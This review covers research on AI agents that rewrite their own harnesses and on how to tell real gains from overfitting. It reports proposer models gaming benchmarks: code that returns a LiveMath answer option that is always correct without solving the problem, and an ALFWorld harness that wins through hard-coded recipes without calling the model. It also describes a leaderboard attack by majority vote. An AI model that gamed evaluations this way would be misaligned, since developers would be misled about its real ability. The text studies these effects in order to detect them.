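Wang, Zhu and colleagues saw the clearest gains in their own study on long games, where they did not look for a harness that works on new tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it. The score rewards finishing levels in few actions compared with a human player.

One version of the agent kept its harness fixed and tried to improve its play. The other could also write notes, skills and tools for itself during the game. Both started from the same well-developed harness and had 2,000 actions per game. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score over 25 public games was 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 with the editable one. The editable harness did better in 19 games and worse in four. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the editable harness raised the average from 21.1 to 38.2.

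Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 with notes alone, and the rest of its gain came with skills and tools. It wrote about 11 tools per game and used them about 130 times. In one game, when GPT-5.6 Terra could only take notes, it kept misreading small symbols and was stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it built one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and won the game in 256 actions.

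The game shows whether a move worked, so this feedback is available in actual use, unlike the hidden tests of a bug-fixing task. The harness has to succeed only in the game it was written for, so the right comparison is a fixed harness with the same number of actions, and no separate test set is needed. The result doesn't show that a tool written for one game would help in another.

The gain also depends on how much room for improvement the model leaves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose models that found the games hard but not impossible. With the newer Claude Opus 5, the developers of the original harness report a perfect score on all 25 games when the agent can edit only its notes. In a second set of long games, where the agents started from Claude Code and Codex, the advantage of an editable harness was smaller: 54.7 against 48.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, and 49.8 against 45.9 with GPT-5.4.

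## Harness-Delta Attribution: held-out gains that are not general improvements

If a benchmark has a flaw, an edit that exploits it raises the score on held-out tasks too. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such edits by separating the gains of evolved harnesses by cause. It covers 25 runs of three systems, including 16 runs of Meta-Harness.

### What Meta-Harness reads and edits

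*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) gives a coding agent, the proposer, a folder with the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier candidate. The proposer chooses which files to read, typically 82 per round in the most demanding runs. It writes new harnesses, each a single Python program that controls the prompts, the memory and the order of steps around a fixed base model. The aim is the highest average score on the search set, sometimes weighed against prompt length, and the proposer never sees test results. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

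On text classification, the median candidate scored 50.0% on the search set when the proposer could read the transcripts and 34.6% when it had only code and scores. But a proposer that reads transcripts can also notice regularities in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues argue that coding models tend to write coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded solutions, and that a person can spot hard-coding by reading the program. Ding and colleagues' results support the claim that a person can spot hard-coding this way, but not the claim that models tend to avoid it.

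### How the method divides a gain

The method starts with the gain on the search set, which is the evolved harness's score minus the original's. A significance test checks whether the gain could easily be due to chance, and if so the analysis stops there. Otherwise, an analysis agent builds two more harnesses for comparison:

- The scaled baseline is the original harness with about as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, the original might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote.
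- The neutralized harness is the evolved one with every detected shortcut disabled and everything else left in place.

The three parts of the gain are then

overfitting = score of the evolved harness − score of the neutralized harness

extra computation = score of the scaled baseline − score of the original harness

general remainder = score of the neutralized harness − score of the scaled baseline

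and they always add up to the whole gain.

An edit counts as overfitting if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or the search set instead of making the agent better at the intended task. This includes constant answers, lookup tables, code that bypasses the model, and rules that depend on how the benchmark was built.

One run with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, shows all three parts of the gain. The evolved harness solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the original. One edit warned the agent that its patch was too large once it had added 12 lines or deleted 8, limits the proposer had taken from successful and failed attempts on the search tasks. Disabling the warning lost three of the 13 tasks. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, and the original solved another three of the 13 when given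 three attempts per task instead of two. The other seven tasks, or 54% of the gain, came from edits such as one that told the agent when a command had not changed any file.

### Results for the 16 Meta-Harness runs

The proposer in these runs was Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the base models were small and open. The table averages the published shares for each benchmark. CREATE has its own scale with no upper limit.

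| Benchmark | Runs | Search gain | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 5 | 38 to 100 points | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 5 | 20 to 77 points | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| CREATE (lists of varied answers) | 2 | 7.5 to 37.9 | 0% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 4 | 8 to 33 points | 6% | 7% | 87% |
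| All | 16 | – | 56% | 14% | 30% |

Ding and colleagues also report that, on ALFWorld alone, overfitting accounted for an average of 89% of the search gain. That average covers the five runs in the table and a sixth with SkillOpt, a system that edits only a written document of instructions, where the share was 44%. Over the 21 runs of all three systems that had a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

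The results differed greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Most of the gain on bug fixing remained in both comparisons, but almost none of the gain on household chores did.

### An answer option that was always correct

In 21 of the 35 LiveMath search questions, one option was "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven". It was the right answer all 21 times.

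Ding and colleagues cite a different source for LiveMath, but this wording matches an option in *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Models can sometimes solve a multiple-choice question by testing each option instead of deriving the answer. To prevent this shortcut, *LiveMathematicianBench* replaces the correct answer to some questions with this sentence, so that a model would have to find the true statement and then work out that a stronger one exists. But the sentence appears only as a replacement for the correct answer, so a model that recognizes it can choose it without doing any mathematics.

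All three systems found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searched for the sentence and returned that option without calling the model. SkillOpt's instructions made that option the default, and AHE added a rule about the pattern to the system prompt.

The test set had the same flaw in 53 of its 124 questions. With the smallest base model, Meta-Harness's final harness answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. Random guessing among five options would get 20%. The overall test score of 60% is a fair estimate of how the harness would do on more questions made the same way, but it is a poor guide to how it would do on questions without the special option.

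The same thing could happen to the bug-fixing agent with its 600 tasks. If the developers had kept only bugs that a person could fix within an hour, most fixes in the search, validation and test sets would be short. A rule against long patches would then pass every test but hinder the agent on larger bugs. Ding and colleagues' sample from SWE-bench had this one-hour limit, which may have made the patch-size warning look more useful than it is.

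### A harness that stopped calling the model

In ALFWorld, an agent types commands to do chores in a simulated house, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. For the smallest base model, the evolved harness grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and solved all 50 search games without ever calling the model. It had a table of where to look for 47 kinds of object, patterns that matched the wording of the tasks, and fixed recipes, such as using the microwave for heating.

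This harness also won 93.3% of the 120 test games, although Ding and colleagues had deliberately made the split hard. The search games covered three types of chore in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. The test games added bedrooms and three new types of chore, including cooling an object. The harness had a recipe for cooling, even though the search set contained no such task. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer, the model that wrote the edits, may have learned about this popular benchmark in training. If so, the proposer had information about the test tasks even though they were excluded from the search.

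Whether this is a failure depends on the program's purpose. It wins 93% of ALFWorld games without any model calls, which would satisfy someone who only wanted to win those games. For a general household assistant, the score is misleading because the program depends on fixed phrases. Its cooling recipe looks for the word "cool", so it would probably fail if asked to chill the tomato.

### Choosing by validation score

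Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set would prevent such overfitting. They showed the proposer each candidate's overall validation score, but not the validation tasks or transcripts. At the end of each run, they tested the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score.

Choosing by validation score raised the average test result by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it slightly on CREATE. It helped in 10 of the 16 runs and hurt in 6. If helping and hurting were equally likely, a split at least this favorable would occur almost a quarter of the time. The choice was noisy because the validation sets were small: LiveMath had only 18 questions and SWE-bench only 24 tasks.

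The small gain on LiveMath also has a cause that more validation questions would not remove. The special option appears in the validation questions too, so a harness that exploits it gets a high validation score. Validation can filter out an edit that works only on the search tasks, but not one that works throughout the benchmark.

In 14 of the 16 runs, the harness chosen by validation still gained less on the test tasks than the harness chosen by search score gained on the search tasks. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that overfitting remains, but part of the gap would come from selection luck even without any shortcuts.

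### Tests that tell the cases apart

The most direct check is to run the frozen harness on tasks from another source. Lee and colleagues tested their harness on nine text-classification data sets that they had not used in the search. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method, so a harness evolved with Meta-Harness can be useful beyond the benchmark used in its search.

Even a change in task layout can reveal that gains are not general. *SkillEvoReg* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed SkillOpt through eight passes over a set of spreadsheet tasks and tested it both on similar tasks and on tasks of the same kind in more varied workbooks. The score on the varied workbooks peaked at 46.67% after the fourth pass and then fell to 37.50%, while the score on the similar tasks reached 61.67%. A developer who watched only the similar tasks would have run four passes too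 many. This was a single run, but the growing gap is what one would expect if later edits fit the layout of the search tasks.

Extra computation needs a different check, because it raises scores on new tasks as well. CREATE rewards long lists of varied answers, and one evolved harness made 20 model calls per question to produce them. Giving the original harness the same computation recovered 49% of the evolved harness's gain. With another base model, the original harness with extra computation beat the evolved one. More calls may still be worthwhile, but a developer can add them without searching for a new harness, as the equal-budget comparisons on Terminal-Bench also suggested.

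*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) extended this comparison by giving the original and evolved harnesses up to 128 attempts per task. On a set of 100 legal questions, a Meta-Harness search raised the single-attempt score by 25 points. With 64 attempts, however, the evolved harness solved only three more questions than the original. It had mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer occasionally, which is useful when only one attempt is allowed but is not a new ability.

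Kim and colleagues also found an edit that did make new tasks solvable. Some HotpotQA questions require the agent to look up one fact before it can find the next. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and for one question about a film producer it never found the right page in 128 attempts. The evolved harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The edit doesn't depend on a particular question, so it should help wherever one search depends on the result of another.

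Removing one edit at a time shows which edits a gain depends on. If removing an edit lowers the score only on questions with a particular feature, such as the special option in LiveMath, the edit probably exploits that feature. As with tampering, someone still has to judge whether the edit is legitimate.

### Who decides that an edit is overfitting

In Ding and colleagues' method, the analysis agent makes this judgement using written definitions and examples. A person reviews how it matches the computation and which edits it disables. The paper doesn't name the model behind the agent or report how often its classifications are wrong or how often two reviewers would agree. A reviewer who checks the agent's list can remove a false alarm but may not notice a shortcut the agent missed.

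Some of the classifications are debatable. SkillOpt's instructions for ALFWorld included advice to look for food on countertops and in fridges before trying cabinets. Ding and colleagues count such advice as overfitting to the simulator, but it also applies to most real kitchens.

AHE's rule for LiveMath is an even less clear case. Ding and colleagues say it tells the model to choose the special option without solving the problem, and they attribute the entire 48.6-point gain to overfitting. But the prompt lines they print tell the model to choose that option if a stronger true statement exists, which is what the option means. The rule may have helped partly by correcting the model's tendency to dismiss an odd-looking answer. Testing the rule on questions where the option is sometimes wrong would settle this.

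Ding and colleagues call their overfitting share a lower bound because the agent may miss some shortcuts. But the share is a lower bound only if the edits the agent disables are shortcuts, because any score lost by disabling a useful rule also counts as overfitting.

Harness-Delta Attribution calls the remainder an upper bound on general improvement, and its results show why. In two of the SWE-bench runs, the remainder was 100% of the gain, yet both harnesses did worse than the original on the test tasks. The method has no separate category for luck, so lucky gains are counted in the remainder. With 48 tasks and an even chance of solving each, the best of 20 equally good candidates would appear to gain about 13 points by luck alone. The gains in these two runs were 8 and 12.5 points. The effect would be smaller on real tasks because they vary in difficulty, but the significance test does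 not account for choosing the winner as the best of many candidates.

The two main examples don't depend on the agent's judgement, because anyone can count how often the special option is correct or confirm that a program never calls the model. The exact shares would be more convincing if Ding and colleagues had measured the agent's accuracy on planted shortcuts, as Wang, Zhang and Shao did for tampering.

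## VERSE: what repeated validation feedback gives away

Validation scores become less reliable as a search reuses them, even on a benchmark without shortcuts, because every result that influences a later edit carries some information about the validation tasks. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns a detailed validation summary after every round and derives a limit on how misleading the scores can become.

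### An optimizer that tests its drafts

In VERSE, an agent called the optimizer edits the harness of a separate coding agent. It can also rewrite its own harness, including its prompts, skills, tools, notes and hooks (code that runs automatically at fixed points). The system loads the optimizer's new code only after a safety check and a test run. Scoring, selection and the budget for each round are locked, and the weights of both models stay fixed.

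The tasks come from SWE-rebench, a collection of bug-fixing tasks that grows every month. There are 110 search tasks, 50 validation tasks and 108 test tasks, and the test tasks come from a later month than the others. In each of six rounds, the optimizer reads transcripts from the search tasks and writes three candidates. The system compares them on up to 12 search tasks and runs only the winner on the validation set.

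The verification tool lets the optimizer try an edit before submitting it. In the simplest version, the optimizer runs a draft on one search task, sees whether the tests pass, reads the transcript and revises the draft.

After the validation run, the optimizer receives a summary with

- the share of validation tasks solved in every round so far,
- the names of up to 30 validation tasks that the latest edit fixed or broke, and whether each change held when the system repeated the task,
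- how often the harness code raised errors, with the two most common messages.

The optimizer never sees the content of these tasks or their transcripts.

### Results from single searches

Wang, Ge and colleagues first added self-editing and the simple verification tool to Meta-Harness, separately and together. Each row of the table comes from one search, and each score is the average of three runs on the test tasks.

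| Optimizer | Edits its own harness | Can test drafts | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial harness) | – | – | 33.95% |
| Meta-Harness | No | No | 39.20% |
| With self-editing | Yes | No | 31.79% |
| With simple verification | No | Yes | 39.81% |
| With both | Yes | Yes | 41.05% |

The 31.79% score is a second measurement of the initial harness, which the system selected again because no edited version had beaten it on the validation set. The self-editing optimizer without verification gained nothing, and the two-point difference from 33.95% is noise.

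One of its early edits caused errors that testing could have prevented. The edit added a hook to rescue runs that stopped early, but the hook returned output in a format the system rejected, which caused errors in 13 of the 50 validation runs. The optimizer didn't notice until the next round. When the optimizer had the verification tool, it ran its first hooks on a real task before submitting them, and the submitted harness raised no errors in validation.

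Luck on the validation set may also have mattered. In the search without verification, the initial harness solved 20 of the 50 tasks and the first edited version solved 19. The search with verification ended with a harness that also solved 20. If the initial harness had solved 18 in the search without verification, the system would probably have kept an edited version, perhaps even the one with the broken hook.

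The full system adds several aids. It cuts a failed transcript down to the few steps that reproduce the failure, and it keeps a record of which fixes lasted. Its verification tool tests a draft on up to three tasks and counts a task as fixed only if it passes twice. Two further tools replay a recorded failure or change one step to see whether that step caused it. Wang, Ge and colleagues added this system to four existing optimizers, including HarnessX, which summarizes transcripts on demand:

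| Existing optimizer | Alone | With VERSE, no self-editing | With VERSE and self-editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-Harness | 39.20% | 34.57% | 42.28% |
| AHE | 33.95% | 37.96% | 35.19% |
| Self-Harness | 29.63% | 40.12% | 34.88% |
| HarnessX | 32.72% | 38.89% | 35.80% |
| Average | 33.9% | 37.9% | 37.0% |

The headline result is 42.28%, but it is the best of four versions on the test set, so it probably overstates what VERSE achieves, and the averages are a better guide. On average, the four existing optimizers did no better than the initial harness, much like AHE in the earlier retest on separate tasks. VERSE added three to four points. Self-editing added nothing further on these tasks, but it did on 107 newer tasks in five programming languages, where the averages were 27.9% for the existing optimizers, 30.7% with VERSE and 34.0% with VERSE and self-editing. The version that scored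 42.28% solved 37.69% of the newer tasks.

Every figure in this table also comes from a single search. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran the search three times only with two other models, which they do not name. In those runs, adding VERSE with self-editing to HarnessX gave an average of 32.8%, compared with 28.4% for HarnessX alone and 28.7% for the initial harness. The three VERSE searches ended within a point of each other, so this gain is unlikely to come from one lucky search.

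### How far the best of 20 scores overshoots

In the first section's example, picking the best of 20 equally good candidates on 200 tasks overstated its score by more than six points. VERSE has only 50 validation tasks, so the bias can be larger. If each candidate would again solve half of all tasks of this kind, the standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071

or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would look about 13 points too good.

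The bias is smaller in a real search if candidates succeed and fail on the same tasks, because their scores then rise and fall together. VERSE also selects from only seven harnesses, the initial one and one from each round, and it reruns the best two before choosing. In the search that led to 42.28%, the chosen harness solved 22 of the 50 validation tasks, or 44%, so there is no sign of a large overestimate. But a single score on 50 tasks is too imprecise to rule one out.

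### A guarantee for one frozen candidate

The example assumed that all the candidates were equally good. A guarantee has to hold whatever the candidates are like. It starts with a single candidate, frozen before anyone runs it on the n tasks that will measure it. The tasks must be a random sample of the kind of task the developers care about, and each score must lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives

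chance that the measured and true scores differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Let d be the chance of error that the developers are willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/d) / (2n))

For n = 500 and d = 0.05, this is √(3.69 / 1000) ≈ 0.061. The measured score is within about 6 points of the true score with at least 95% probability.

### Counting the candidates that feedback could lead to

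The guarantee fails if the candidate depends on earlier results from the same tasks. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) restore a guarantee by counting the candidates those results could have led to.

Suppose the gate answers each submission only with "accept" or "reject", which is one bit of information. Suppose also that everything else that influences the search is fixed, including the search tasks and the model's random choices. Then the first candidate is fixed too, and there are two possible next candidates after one answer, four after two, and 2^b after b answers. The validation tasks determine which of these the search reaches, but the list of possible candidates doesn't depend on them.

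So it is enough to make the guarantee hold for every candidate on the list at once. The chance that at least one of them has an error above ε is at most the sum of their separate chances:

2^b × 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to d gives

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

For 20 accept/reject answers on 500 tasks, with d still 0.05, the guaranteed margin is √((13.86 + 3.69) / 1000) ≈ 0.132, or about 13 points, roughly double the earlier margin. If the developers had instead written 20 candidates before seeing any results, the bound would have to cover only those 20, and the margin would be about 8 points.

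The answers count even if the agent never sees them, because the gate's decision determines which harness the agent edits next. Hiding the validation scores reduces the feedback but doesn't eliminate it.

A gate that rejects most candidates reveals less than one bit per answer. Twenty answers with at most three acceptances can form only 1,351 sequences instead of about a million, which lowers the margin to about 10 points. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) count sequences this way for agents that train machine-learning models. They allow 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, counting the first submission as an improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh. With 500 examples, the same formula gives 7.5 and 15 points.

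### The bound for VERSE's own feedback

VERSE's summary reveals much more than one bit. The number of possible answers for a single round on 50 tasks shows how much:

| Feedback | Possible answers | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted or rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Number of tasks solved | 51 | 5.7 |
| Names of three tasks that changed, each fixed or broken | 156,800 | 17 |
| Result of every task | 2^50 | 50 |

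Naming three changed tasks can therefore reveal almost as much as 20 accept/reject answers. In an appendix, Wang, Ge and colleagues extend the counting argument to any kind of feedback:

ε = √((ln F + ln(2R(T + 1)/d)) / (2n))

Here F is the number of different sequences of summaries that the optimizer could receive over the whole search, T is the number of rounds, and R is the largest number of times the system scores any one harness. The extra factor R(T + 1) makes the bound cover every validation score in the search, not just the final candidate's.

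For VERSE, n is 50, T is 6 and R is 2. If d is 0.05, the bound is 25 points with no feedback and 55 points if the optimizer learns only the number of tasks solved in each round. Wang, Ge and colleagues count up to 3^50 possible lists of changed tasks per round, since each task may be fixed, broken or unchanged. Two such lists are enough to push the bound above 100 points, which makes it useless. They acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the logarithm of F is small compared with the number of tasks.

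A second version bounds the average overestimate of the selected harness instead of the largest plausible error. Without feedback, the bound is 14 points. The best of seven equally good candidates with independent scores would look about 10 points too good, so the bound is fairly close when selection is the only cause of the overestimate.

None of this affects VERSE's published test scores, because the search never used the test results. The bound concerns how far the developers could trust the validation scores if they had no test set.

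### Why a search usually does better than the bound

These bounds are worst-case guarantees. They cover every possible way of using the answers, including a deliberate attempt to fit the validation tasks, so a bound of 13 points for 20 answers doesn't mean that the score will be 13 points too high.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attempt on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard. The attacker has to label a set of examples as 0 or 1 and knows nothing about them. They submit many random lists of labels, keep the lists that score above 50%, and take a majority vote for each example. The kept lists are slightly more accurate than chance on the examples used for scoring, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 examples and 200 random lists, the final list would score about 64% on the leaderboard but would still be right only half the time on new examples.

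A bug-fixing harness can't easily do this, because it can't choose which validation tasks to pass. An agent that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, could do it more easily, provided it could recognize the individual questions.

Bertran and colleagues tested how much ordinary searches overfit. After an agent had found a good way to train a model, they condensed its method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent given this prompt and the training data, but no validation results, could usually match the original performance. A prompt that short can hold few details of the validation set, so the gain had to come from a more general method.

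The result was different when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points where the score improved, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These advantages disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. Developers could apply the same test to an evolved harness by asking a fresh agent to rebuild it from a brief description and checking how much of the gain remains.

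### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose a way to answer many questions about the same validation set without revealing much about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each candidate's score on the search set with its score on the validation set, which they call the holdout set. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B of detailed answers. Add random noise to the threshold.
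2. For each candidate, calculate the difference between its two scores and compare it with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise to each comparison.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the search score. The agent learns only that the validation score is close to it.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, return the validation score with noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
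5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the noise is small. If a candidate scores 56% on the search set and 55% on the validation set, the agent receives the answer 56%. If a candidate scores 61% on the search set and 50% on the validation set, the agent receives an answer near 50%, which uses up one detailed answer. The noise limits how much any single validation task can affect an answer, so the agent can't use a series of answers to work out which tasks it passed.

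On large sets, this allows a huge number of questions as long as few candidates overfit. On a few hundred tasks it costs too much. One of the conditions for their guarantee is

n ≥ 2B / (στ)

where τ is the allowed difference between the validation score and the true score. For 500 tasks, an allowed difference of 10 points and a budget of just one detailed answer, σ must be at least 0.04. The combined noise in each comparison then has a standard deviation of about 25 points, which would hide almost any real overfitting.

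Less noise requires more tasks. To guarantee accurate answers as well, Dwork and colleagues set the noise level based on the number of candidates. For 20 candidates and an error of 10 points, the noise is so low that the condition above requires about 140,000 tasks. A developer could still use less noise on a small set, but without the guarantee.

A harness search would also use up the budget quickly. The agent studies its transcripts from the search tasks, so a gap of several points between the two scores is normal.

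### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method for competition leaderboards, where most submissions don't beat the best earlier one. The Ladder keeps the best score reported so far and a fixed step size. For each new candidate:

1. Calculate the validation score.
2. If it exceeds the best reported score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step, report it, and make it the new best.
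3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

If the step is 4 points and the best score is 52%, the evaluator reports 52% for a candidate that scores 55%. It reports 56% for one that scores 57%, and 56% becomes the new best. The agent can't tell whether an unsuccessful candidate missed by one task or by fifty. The Infinity Machine uses its noise band for the opposite purpose, to accept small losses.

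The Ladder limits feedback because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by a given step only a limited number of times. Its error bound therefore grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it starts high. For 20 candidates on 500 tasks, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives a bound of about 40 points even with the best step size, whereas counting plain accept/reject answers gave 13 points. The Ladder's bound becomes the tighter of the two only with several hundred candidates, when both are too loose to be useful on 500 tasks.

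According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows with the inverse cube of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. This number also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A harness search that keeps a separate best score for each of several lineages would probably need more examples for the same reason.

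The Ladder also hides small improvements. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that sets the step automatically from how much two candidates' results differ from task to task, much like the paired test for a frozen candidate. If two versions of a harness get different results on 20% of 200 tasks, the step is about 3.2 points. A version that is truly two points better would show a gain larger than the step only about a third of the time, and an equally good version would show one about one time in six.

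In practice, the Ladder did well on larger sets. With 4,000 labels, it kept the majority-vote attack within the error expected from chance, while the usual leaderboard reported a strongly inflated score. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the Ladder's rankings nearly matched the originals. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder did little harm but not that it was needed.

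Bertran and colleagues went further and told their agents only whether each model beat the best so far. Across eight data sets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, so this feedback was less noisy than it would be on 50 bug-fixing tasks.

VERSE's optimizer learned something useful from its more detailed summary. One edit fixed three validation tasks but broke two others. The optimizer identified that it had tested its draft only on tasks it expected to fix, and it added a rule to also test on a task that already passed. To do this, it needed the number of broken tasks, but not their names. Reporting only the number fixed and the number broken would have given away about 10 bits on 50 tasks, while naming the five tasks could give away about 26.

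## Freezing the candidate and fixing the test in advance

A test set is exempt from the bounds for reused validation tasks only if its results cannot influence the candidate. The freeze therefore has to cover both the agent and the plan for testing it. If only the harness files are frozen, developers could still see some scores and then change the model version, the number of attempts or the statistical test.

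### What the freeze records

For the bug-fixing agent, which has 200 test tasks, the record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Harness files | A hash of every prompt, tool and program file |
| Base model | The exact dated version |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6, high reasoning effort, a list of random seeds |
| Dependencies | A hash of the container image, including all packages |
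| Memory contents | A hash of the notes and skills, which the system restores before every task |
| Budgets | 50 turns, 110,000 tokens and 30 minutes per task |
| Test | 200 named tasks, one attempt each by the old and new harness in the same week, with crashes counted as failures |
| Rule for success | A gain with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 |

Relying on default settings can leave gaps in such a record. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for Claude but left it unspecified for GPT-4o and o3-mini. Repeating their test on those two models therefore depends on the provider's default staying the same.

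Even when every setting is specified, results can differ between runs. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, ran the same prompts twice on 180 questions, and the answers to two of them switched between right and wrong. Changing only the whitespace in a prompt moved the score by up to 1.7 points for one small model and 4.2 for another. If a test plan counts any gain as a success, a change would sometimes pass because of this noise alone.

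Developers can also hash the plan. Before collecting data for the second of two experiments, He wrote down the hypotheses, the statistical tests and a rule for the sample size, and later published a dated hash of each version of the plan. He acknowledges that this is weaker than an independent registry. A hash shows that a document hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but the date is only as reliable as the person who wrote it down. Developers can fix this by sending the hash to someone outside the team before the test.

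A plan fixed in advance can still be amended, provided the record shows when each change was made. The paper lists nine amendments, eight made before the data they concerned and one made after. The late amendment corrected a programming error that had shown the editing model the wrong agent's answers in some trials. Those trials were rerun with the same random seeds, and the earlier results stayed in the published files. Pilot results on the test questions were used to set the sample size, but never to guide an edit or choose a candidate.

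### Memory that changes during the test

An agent with long-term memory may write itself a note after every task. If it keeps doing so during the test, the harness that attempts task 200 differs from the one that attempted task 1, and the final score doesn't measure any single version.

The score also starts to depend on the order of the tasks. Suppose tasks 12 to 20 come from the same project, and after task 12 the agent saves a note on how to run that project's tests. The note may help with the next eight tasks, but it would have helped with none of them if task 12 had come last. An ordinary significance test would count any resulting successes as independent evidence, although they all depend on the same note. If the agent also learns whether its fixes passed the hidden tests, it is using the test set as a search set.

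The simplest solution is to restore the recorded memory before every task and discard whatever the agent wrote during the previous one. The agent can still take notes within a task. Cached results, newly installed packages and files in shared folders need the same treatment, because they also carry information from one task to the next.

Some developers want an agent that learns as it works, and restoring its memory between tasks would prevent them from measuring that learning. They can instead freeze the starting memory and the rules for updating it, then treat a whole sequence of tasks as one trial. They would need to run several sequences in different random orders, each starting from the same memory, and compare the results with those of an agent that cannot update its memory.

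### A selection rule and 166 unseen tasks

Developers can also bias a result by picking the final candidate by hand, for example by passing over the top scorer because of something they know about the test tasks. Xie and colleagues picked the candidate by a simple rule instead.

Their system adds a forecasting program to Hyperagents. Before the evaluator runs a proposed edit, the program predicts how the edited agent will do on each task. If the predicted total is below the parent's score, the agent that wrote the edit sees the forecast and can revise the edit once. The system also rewrites the forecasting program every few generations, but adopts a new version only if it makes better predictions about later edits.

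In the coding experiment, every candidate first attempted the same 10 of 60 tasks. It went on to the other 50 only if it solved at least four, and tasks it never attempted counted as failures. After 40 generations, the candidate with the highest score out of 60 won, with ties going to the earliest. The researchers then ran the winner on 166 other tasks that had not been used in the edits or the selection.

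The starting agent solved 27 of those 166 tasks (16.27%). Over five runs, the median gain was 22 tasks (13.25 percentage points) with forecasts and nine tasks (5.42 percentage points) with ordinary Hyperagents.

Both are clean measurements of the chosen agents, but a complete search run used about 170 million tokens on average with forecasts, compared with 49 million without. Xie and colleagues compared the systems at equal token budgets only on the search tasks, where the system with forecasts was 10.9% ahead on the best score so far, averaged over the run. The held-out results therefore don't show how much of the advantage would remain at an equal token budget.

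The first screen may also have held back ordinary Hyperagents. In its median run, only two of the 40 candidates solved enough of the ten tasks to continue, compared with 18 when the system used forecasts. A candidate that can solve 30% of all tasks would fail this screen about two-thirds of the time if the ten tasks were of typical difficulty, even though it is nearly twice as good as the starting agent. A screen with so few tasks needs a threshold that suits the starting agent's score.

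*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) used four sets of mathematics problems for a model that edits its own weights: a training set it could study, a fresh "screen" set each round whose answers it could review, a hidden gate set for accepting edits, and a test set for the final report. The score rose by 2.50 points on the gate set and by 1.45 on the test set. Accepting edits that did well on the gate set partly by luck would produce a gap in this direction.

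### Counting the tasks that changed

Once the bug-fixing agent's developers have frozen a candidate, they run it and the original harness on the same 200 tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, don't help decide which is better. The comparison depends on the tasks where the results differ:

gain = (newly solved − newly failed) / all test tasks

If the edit made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that the tosses would be at least as lopsided as the real result, in either direction. Here are two possible results:

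| | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newly solved | 30 | 24 |
| Newly failed | 14 | 16 |
| Same result with both versions | 156 | 160 |
| Gain | 8 points | 4 points |
| p-value | about 0.02 | about 0.27 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 2 to 14 points | −2 to 10 points |

The first result passes a threshold of 0.05 and the second does not. A split of 24 to 16 or worse is common in 40 coin tosses.

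Pairing the results this way makes a test more sensitive. If the larger gain had raised the score from 50% to 58%, comparing these percentages as if they came from separate sets of tasks would have given a p-value of about 0.11. Most of the variation in that calculation comes from differences in task difficulty, which affect both versions equally and cancel out in the paired comparison.

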